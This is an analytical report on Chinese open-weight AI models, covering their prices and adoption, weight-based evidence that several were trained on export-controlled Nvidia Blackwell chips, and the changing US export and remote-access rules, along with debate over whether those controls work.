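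Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and it doesn't have to recover the cost of developing it. This competition, which closed models don't face, limits what the developer can charge. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page lists uncached input and output at DeepSeek's August peak rates, and at half those rates for customers who can wait up to 24 hours. Its cached input costs three times as much as DeepSeek's, so the agent task costs $0.33 on Doubleword and $0.25 on DeepSeek. Other hosts have undercut DeepSeek in the past. Moonshot's licence conditions for large hosts weaken this competition.

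Open models can also hold down the price of closed ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of ordinary models to about half their price within two quarters, and attributes the drop to R1. Some of that drop may come from including R1's own low price in the comparison.

### Who uses them

Most people who use Chinese models through a website or app never see these prices. Wang and Siler-Evans of RAND tracked visits to the main chatbot sites in 135 countries. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after R1's release, but American sites still had about 93% of visits in August 2025. Chinese models had passed 20% in 11 countries, mostly developing countries or ones with close ties to China. Wang and Siler-Evans think people switched because R1 was finally good enough. Price probably wasn't the reason, since all the main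 services have free versions and about 98% of ChatGPT users pay nothing.

Price matters much more to developers who pay by the token, and Chinese models have gained far more ground among them. The usual evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. According to TechRadar, Juniper Research found that the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on OpenRouter fell from around 70% last year to around 30%. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese.

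These figures cover a small and unusual part of the market. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* estimates that platforms like OpenRouter carry less than 10% of the world's tokens, and says American companies dominate subscriptions and direct sales to large organisations. OpenRouter customers can easily switch models, so they are probably the most sensitive to price. Token counts also exaggerate the commercial importance of cheap models. V4 Flash topped the ranking in late May with 3.43 trillion tokens. At the $0.28 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged before August, those tokens would have brought in less than $1 million, even if all of them had been output.

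Downloads are weaker evidence still, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or thousands of employees. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. But a strong Chinese model doesn't automatically attract users. CAISI also found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as R1 had at the same age. It had less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

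Large American companies use these models. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026), which is very critical of the trend, names Airbnb and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. That doesn't show how much of their work the models do, since a company may use a Chinese model for simple, high-volume jobs and an American one for the rest. The Washington Post's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* describes companies looking for savings as their AI bills rise sharply. A salesperson at a Chinese developer told the paper that many businesses need only "a fraction of the capability" that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The salesperson has a commercial interest in saying so, but the cost per solved task supports the claim for routine work.

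## Which chips the models were trained on, and how the rules have changed

Sellers have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed that they trained V3 and Kimi K2 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell there without a licence until October 2023. The best public evidence of which chips the 2026 models were trained on comes from their weights.

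On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published his analysis of those weights in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He concluded that six models from four Chinese companies were started on Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nobody has reported a US licence to export such chips to China. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips but had not published technical evidence.

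### How weights can reveal a chip

Before training a model, the developer fills its weights with numbers that look random. An algorithm called Philox calculates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, divides this job among many threads, small streams of work that a chip runs in parallel. Each thread writes its numbers to regularly spaced positions in the weights.

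The size of the interval depends on how many threads share the job, which depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example. If 48 threads share the work, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81.

Real chips use far more threads. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 2,048 threads per unit, or 270,336 threads on a Hopper chip, 303,104 on a B200 and 311,296 on a GB200. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on each of the three groups.

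Training then changes most of the weights beyond recognition, but some keep their original values. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the rows for tokens that never appear in the training text can stay exactly the same. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

DePue worked backwards from these remnants to find the seed and the chip. He searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for those that would have produced the surviving numbers. A search that large will turn up some fairly good matches by luck, but he calculated that the best of these would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. He also tested the seeds and layouts he found on weights he had left out of the search.

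### The six matches

The table combines DePue's matches with his rough estimates of how many chips each final training run needed.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
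| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ant Group Ling-3.1-flash | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | GB200 or GB300 | no estimate | no estimate |

Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper. Moonshot's last flagship to match it was Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and MiniMax's was M2.7, from April. In August, Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, released a model that matches Hopper, and in October it released one that matches Blackwell. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, so the six matches probably come from five training runs.

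Other Chinese developers don't seem to have switched. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. His method needs published weights, so it can't be applied to Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max. A Hopper match also reveals little about how a company got its chips, because the H800, H100 and H200 all have the same 132 units. Nvidia sold the H800 legally in China for a time, the H100 has needed a licence since 2022, and the H200 became easier to license in January 2026.

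Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI processors instead of general-purpose graphics chips. DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the published weights, which fits Meituan's account.

### How strong the evidence is

DePue confirmed the matches for two of the Blackwell models on physical chips. For V4-Flash, he ran unmodified PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 surviving rows he had selected. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) that 16 of the remaining rows were highly correlated with the B300's output and that training had partly altered the other eight. An H100, a Hopper chip, couldn't reproduce the V4-Flash rows but did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values in DeepSeek's V3, which the B300 could not. When DePue changed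 the seed by one, the matches disappeared. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows of K3.

He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used, and it gave the right answer every time. One of them is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of training, and the model's weights match a chip with 152 units, as K3's do.

Outside checks of these results have been limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports DePue's statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results independently, but DePue didn't name them, and their employers compete with the companies he examined. By 14 November his public code had data for only five sets of weights, with V4-Pro and K3.1 Pro missing, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The models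 and PyTorch are public, though, so anyone who rents a B300 can repeat the V4-Flash test, and a serious error there should come to light quickly.

The finding that V4-Flash began on a Blackwell chip is therefore very solid. Three further inferences are less secure.

First, the chip used for the other five models might be AMD's MI300X. It has 304 processing units, and DePue found that an MI300X with only 148 or 152 of them switched on produces the same layout as a Blackwell chip. He ruled this out for V4-Flash from small differences in the numbers themselves. He considers it very unlikely for the other five, and a developer would have little obvious reason to switch off half of an expensive chip. AMD also needs a licence to sell the MI300X in China, so the hardware would be no less restricted.

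Second, the fingerprint identifies the type of chip that generated a model's starting weights, which may differ from the type used to train it. A company could in principle generate the starting weights on one Blackwell chip and then train the model on thousands of Hoppers. But the training program normally creates the starting values itself when a run begins, so the simplest explanation is that the same cluster did both. A mixture is possible, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code combines the weights of an older model that started on Hopper with a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

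Third, the numbers don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access to them. A Blackwell chip in Malaysia produces the same numbers as one in Shanghai. DePue therefore doesn't claim that anyone broke the law.

### How many chips

DePue's estimates of chip numbers are much less certain than his identification of the chips. He divides the number of operations in a training run by the number one chip can do, assuming chips run at 35% of peak speed for two to three months. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A B200 can do about 2,250 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 35% of peak it would do 4.1 × 10²¹ in 60 days and 6.1 × 10²¹ in 90. That gives 1,600–2,400 chips, close to his figure of 2,000–2,500. If DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, it would have needed about half as many. The same method gives 2,000–2,500 chips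 for V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

Some press accounts give higher numbers. iXBT reports 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs, while the estimates in the table total roughly 6,600–9,250. DePue seems to have revised the figures, though it isn't clear in which direction. The K3 estimate is especially uncertain. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the calculation gives about 3,300–5,000 chips, which is closer to iXBT's figure. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers aren't confident in their chip counts.

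DePue estimates that the largest cluster cost $150–200 million and all five cost more than half a billion dollars, at about $70,000 per installed chip. These estimates cover only final training runs, not experiments or inference.

### Three routes to restricted chips

Chinese developers have obtained American chips by buying them legally, smuggling them, and renting them in other countries. No estimate covers all three on the same scale, but the available figures give an idea of how large each source is.

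Legal purchases made up most of the supply in the early years. They included DeepSeek's H800s and the H20s that Nvidia sold until April 2025. Nvidia's sales to China and Hong Kong were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. That is a rough upper limit on legal purchases of AI chips that year, because it also includes gaming chips. Legal purchases can't explain the signs that Blackwell chips were used, because the US never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips in China.

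Smuggling is the hardest to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times in November 2026 reports that China has several large clusters of smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but industry insiders told the Journal that these were far from enough to meet training demand. People familiar with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities are investigating, said it had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to go to China. At $70,000 each, every billion dollars would pay for about 14,000 chips, several times the cluster that DePue estimates for K3.

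Remote access means using chips in a foreign data centre over a network, without importing them. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would provide about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027 (UA.News, *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*). It placed about three-quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia, which would be about 18% of China's total at the end of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that a data-centre operator was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is at least ten times as many chips as DePue's best estimate for K3's training run.

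Before November 2026, lawyers generally thought renting was legal, and it was the easiest way to get access to a large Blackwell cluster. Renting is probably the best explanation for most of the fingerprints, though smuggled chips may account for some.

### The H20 and the AI Diffusion Rule

The US tightened and loosened its rules several times after DeepSeek released R1, and the legal position of remote access changed with them.

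In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The decision cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to build export-compliant AI chips for the Chinese market*. AMD, which had made a similar chip for China, lost about $800 million. The administration reversed its decision in July and agreed in August to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had begun to discourage companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns, and few sales followed.

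In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule. Sellers would have needed a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, that would have been largely exempt. Most other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap, and sellers could have shipped up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to any one customer without a licence. (TPP, or total processing performance, measures arithmetic speed in the US chip rules.) The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

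In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it, which took 18 months. In the meantime, data centres in Southeast Asia kept buying Nvidia's best chips and renting them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced chips. A 2023 rule already barred sellers from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS hadn't expressly said whether this covered a company that only rented time on the chips.

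### The H200 and the May 2026 guidance

The next change made it easier to sell chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and in January 2026 BIS put this into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Instead of presuming it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, BIS would decide case by case. The chips had to be on sale in the United States already, and exporters had to show that sales to China wouldn't leave American customers short.

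The H200 is a far better training chip than the H20. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's 2,368, and its memory is faster. Its TPP is still less than a third of the B300's. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) reports that Nvidia is now allowed to sell the H200 and H20 in China if the US government gets 25% of the revenue.

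It's unclear how many H200s have reached China. A summary attached to the Wall Street Journal's article mentions US approval for nearly 900,000 AI chip shipments but doesn't specify whether Nvidia delivered them. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh's article based on Nikkei Asia's reporting, describes Nvidia as having lost access to China's domestic market. If so, the January policy has added little to China's supply.

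On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to a different section of the regulations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies could argue that the requirement no longer applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as ending this ambiguity.

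After the guidance, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore clearly needed a licence to buy Blackwell chips, but a Singaporean company could apparently still buy them and rent them to that subsidiary. Many Chinese developers were already renting chips this way.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) describes the remote access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement that the law firm WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties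 to a former Megaspeed executive.

Its main provision applies to data centres outside the United States. Anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

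*BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that the limit is equivalent to 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. All five of DePue's best estimates are above this, including the 500–600 Blackwells for MiniMax's M3. The limit still allows a fair amount of training. At 35% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP of chips could pre-train V4-Pro in about 14 months and V4-Flash in less than four. A developer could rent that much without a licence only if the data centre had no other Chinese customers, because the limit applies to all of them together.

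The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a data centre in Malaysia begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit, it needs BIS's permission even if it bought the chips lawfully. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that data centres already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to American chips. Chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app, are exempt if the company files with BIS.

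Anyone selling chips to a data centre must find out who its clients are and collect the results of its checks on them, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips through a shell company in a third country.

A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except in deals that involve only preapproved companies.

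A third part of the rule covers AI chips that Chinese companies design themselves and pay foreign factories to make. Factories will find it harder to show that such chips fall outside the controls, which limits one way for Chinese companies to replace Nvidia's hardware. The change also affects chip designers elsewhere, notably in Israel, who can't get the quicker form of authorisation and will have to wait for individual approval.

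### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country aren't exported. A Chinese company could still rent Blackwell chips from an American provider, as Tencent has reportedly done from Oracle. The Wall Street Journal's sources say Chinese companies are already looking for capacity in the US and Europe through local firms with no obvious connection to China. They also say these arrangements are risky, and that it will be difficult to find clusters large enough to train a new model.

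It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to regulate renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. This makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had that authority. Its best answer is that the new rule regulates the chips and what their owners do with them, and the chips remain under US jurisdiction after export.

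BIS also claims that some remote access was already illegal. On its reading, the 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China covered chips bought for a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company, with a threshold of 50%. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS's reading holds, some of the Blackwell clusters that DePue detected may have involved violations even if nobody smuggled a chip; otherwise, those clusters were probably lawful. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and most objections will probably concern the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres.

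### What has followed

The Malaysian government chose to comply with the new restrictions, and on 18 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data-centre operators should follow them, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has much to lose from a dispute because data centres and cloud computing, which accounted for 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, need a steady supply of American chips. BIS has also warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or stricter licensing, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

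On 24 November the US added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist. Malaysia then told operators not to host or serve the blacklisted companies, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The next day Malaysia's second finance minister said the two governments were in talks and would find common ground. In the worst case calculated by the bank CIMB, a six-month disruption to Malaysian data centres, with a quarter of ongoing construction postponed, would take only 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027.

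The effect on Chinese customers could be much greater. Bankers are reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips and provide computing power to ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". China's commerce ministry condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls, while John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed it. Congress is considering giving itself the power to block individual export licences. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended stopping any chip exports to China that would take manufacturing or AI capacity away from the US.

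### Compute shortages in China

Chinese developers were short of computing power well before the November rule. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting use after it launched K3.1 Pro. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research, especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power.

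Since mid-November DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot, for example by limiting the length of documents it accepts. People familiar with the matter said the company was moving its computing power to training. The new rule probably hasn't cut off much capacity yet, because existing data centres have until February to get a licence. But the timing suggests a link, and DeepSeek may be hurrying to finish training while it can still rent chips. Or it may have too few chips for everything it wants to do.

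These shortages are evidence that chips constrain Chinese developers, but they don't show how much the export controls contribute. American developers also limit how much customers can use popular models. A company that prices its model very low will attract more use than it can serve, whatever chips it has.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

If developers lose access to rented Nvidia chips, they will have to rely mainly on Huawei. The most important test is V5, DeepSeek's next flagship, which the company is training on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Nikkei Asia reports that the Ascend 950 will be the main platform and that DeepSeek aims to finish the project in 2027. The Journal's sources said success would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training. So far there is little evidence that they can. MiniMax designed M4 to run on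 Huawei's 950DT, but that is inference rather than training, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is not a frontier model.

Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. The 950DT has 13% of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB300, so if all 750,000 were 950DTs, they would equal roughly 100,000 GB300s in peak speed. A training run of V4-Pro's size needs only a few thousand Blackwell chips, but all of China's developers have to share Huawei's supply, and they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Real performance will also be lower than the peak figure, because a developer needs about eight Huawei chips to replace one GB300 and loses time on communication between them.

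Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, using its experience in telecommunications networks. It has installed many of its new chips in a data centre in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that this data centre, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States.

Huawei's output is limited mostly by US controls on chip-making equipment, which make it hard for Chinese factories to produce advanced chips in large numbers. Huawei plans to release two new AI chips in 2027 and more in 2028 and 2029, but they will still trail Nvidia's best, according to the companies' published specifications. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could push Chinese technology companies to take domestic chips more seriously, though she expects progress to "take a while". To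 switch, developers would also have to rewrite much of their software, since most large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. DeepSeek has begun that work, and the rest of the industry would have only a short time to do the same before the rented chips run out.

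## Whether cheap models show that chip controls have failed

If the best Chinese models still depend on American chips, it seems odd to say that restricting those chips has failed. Yet people have said so since R1 came out. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published nine days after the release, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

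1. The US introduced the controls to hold back Chinese AI.
2. DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models anyway, at a much lower cost.
3. DeepSeek managed this because the shortage of chips forced its engineers to use computing power efficiently.
4. So the controls failed, and may even have sped China up.

Brookings said the conclusion depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. Later versions of the argument are less cautious. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are adapting to hardware limits and aren't really inhibited by them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that any performance gap created by the controls will last.

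Failing and backfiring are different things. The controls failed if China would be about where it is now without them, and they backfired if it would be further behind without them. Both claims compare the present with a world that nobody can observe. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised this at a House hearing in April 2025, asking "where might [China's industry] be if U.S. policy had been different?" (CyberScoop reported the exchange.)

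### What the controls were meant to do

Supporters of the controls say that the aim was to limit China's total computing power, so one good model proves little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) makes this case. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei writes that he doesn't believe anyone designed the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He argues that it is easy to hide a billion dollars of trade but not a hundred billion.

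The October 2022 chip rule failed by officials' own standard. According to Allen's House testimony *DeepSeek* (2025), his government sources had expected the rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip for China. Instead, Nvidia took finished A100 chips and blew fuses on them to slow their links. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't close the gap until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia's total sales to China exceeded $9 billion. Allen sees "some merit" in the claim that the controls didn't restrain China's AI sector, but he rejects the claim that DeepSeek proved large numbers of top chips unnecessary.

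DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule failed to block, so the model is limited evidence of what a Chinese company could do under a stricter rule. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that if the US had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100.

The signs of Blackwell chips in the 2026 models complicate the argument in the same way. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) notes that the finding casts doubt on both the controls and the idea that China is catching up. A developer that went to the trouble of getting restricted chips presumably thought it needed them.

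### Cheaper for everyone, better for those with more chips

A better training method lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect, adapting an idea about training data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

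In their model, a company that spends i dollars gets f_h(i) operations, and those operations produce a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Cheaper chips and better training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. This effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a company that still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a far better classifier than the one from 2017.

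Suppose one developer has 1 unit of compute, a second has 10, and methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, the first developer can build a model that originally took 9 units, which nearly matches the second developer's original model. By then, the second developer can build one that would originally have taken 90. Under these assumptions, a low-cost model can come close to an older leading model while the leader stays ahead.

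The replies to Brookings rely heavily on this point. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimates that, at the usual rate of progress, a final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost about $3 million by early 2025, so V3's $5.6 million was not especially low. V3 was a better model than GPT-4, which makes the comparison a little unfair to DeepSeek. The article adds that with more chips DeepSeek could have trained a stronger model, made some discoveries earlier and served more users. The Foundation for American Innovation compares compute to fuel, arguing that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That is true for those with large reserves of compute, but a developer with little compute can also do more with it, and whether that is enough depends on what the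 developer is trying to do.

Pilz and colleagues describe cases where the leader's advantage shrinks. If a task has a performance ceiling, as recognising handwritten digits does, extra compute eventually adds almost nothing and followers catch up. Much routine office work may be like this, which would explain why many customers are content with a model that is six months behind. Leaders can also publish a model's weights, so others don't need the compute to train it. But leaders often keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

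### How long a compute gap lasts

The two effects can be turned into an estimate of the lag. Call a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods its effective compute. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower always has 1/R as much as the leader. The follower today is then where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. If that was L months ago,

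g^(L/12) = R, so L = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g.

A plausible value of g for the leading American companies is 15, assuming that each year their hardware grows fivefold and their methods become three times better. The methods figure is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. The hardware figure is a round number, somewhat above the growth at OpenAI, which quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. With R = 10, the lag is 12 × 2.30 ÷ 2.71, or about 10 months.

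The table shows the lag in months for other ratios under the low, central and high estimates of progress in methods, with hardware growth held at fivefold a year.

| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Methods improve 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 21 | 17 | 14 |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio R, so even a very large advantage in compute gives a fairly short lead. With g = 15, each doubling of R adds about three months. If the controls halved China's compute, they would therefore lengthen the lag by about three months, which is less than the difference between CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in spring 2026. Controls could greatly reduce China's supply of chips and still have an effect on benchmark comparisons that is hard to notice.

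By the same formula, a lag of eight months implies that the leader has about 6 times the follower's effective compute, and a lag of four months implies about 2.5 times.

The actual gap in hardware seems to be larger. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, by Epoch AI's count. The ratio is about 14, which gives a predicted lag of 12 months. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding them brings the ratio down to nine or ten and the predicted lag to about 10 months. Counting rented chips would reduce the predicted lag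 further.

Chinese developers are probably a few months closer to the frontier than you would expect from their hardware. This could be because a shortage of chips made them more efficient, but it could also be because of distillation, or because American companies use many of their chips for things other than language models.

The formula keeps R constant, but if American hardware grew fivefold a year while Chinese hardware grew threefold, the lag would lengthen by about two months a year. It also assumes that everyone has the same methods. A follower whose methods were six months out of date would effectively have 1.7 times less compute, which would add two to three months to the lag. The formula treats compute as one pool, although developers have to divide theirs between training and serving customers. Nor does it account for a new kind of training in which a small amount of compute still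 produces large gains, so R1's four-month lag is weak evidence about the overall ratio.

The formula also doesn't show how much of R is due to the controls. American companies have more money and would have more chips anyway. If R is 6 now and would be 3 without the controls, the controls account for about three of the eight months.

### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Scarcity shaped some of DeepSeek's work, such as its workarounds for the slow links between H800 chips. Supporters of the controls mostly accept this but doubt that it mattered much. The Foundation for American Innovation says nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better with 90% less computing power. RAND argues that small startups would lead the field if having fewer chips led to better ideas, and that scarcity limits how many experiments a company can run.

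Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guesses was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If that is right, DeepSeek wasn't very short of chips, and its efficiency needs another explanation. But the same estimate would undercut his claim in that essay that the controls "are actually working", because they can't have been affecting DeepSeek much at that point.

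The controls would have backfired only if scarcity led Chinese developers to efficiency gains that outweighed the compute they lost. Even on the slowest plausible estimate of the long-run trend, V3's saving over GPT-4 was only about twice what was expected, or somewhat more if we adjust for V3 being the better model. By RAND's figure of 6.7, that isn't enough to make up for being limited to H20s. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could use whatever it had learned from scarcity, and an improvement that both sides adopt leaves R unchanged.

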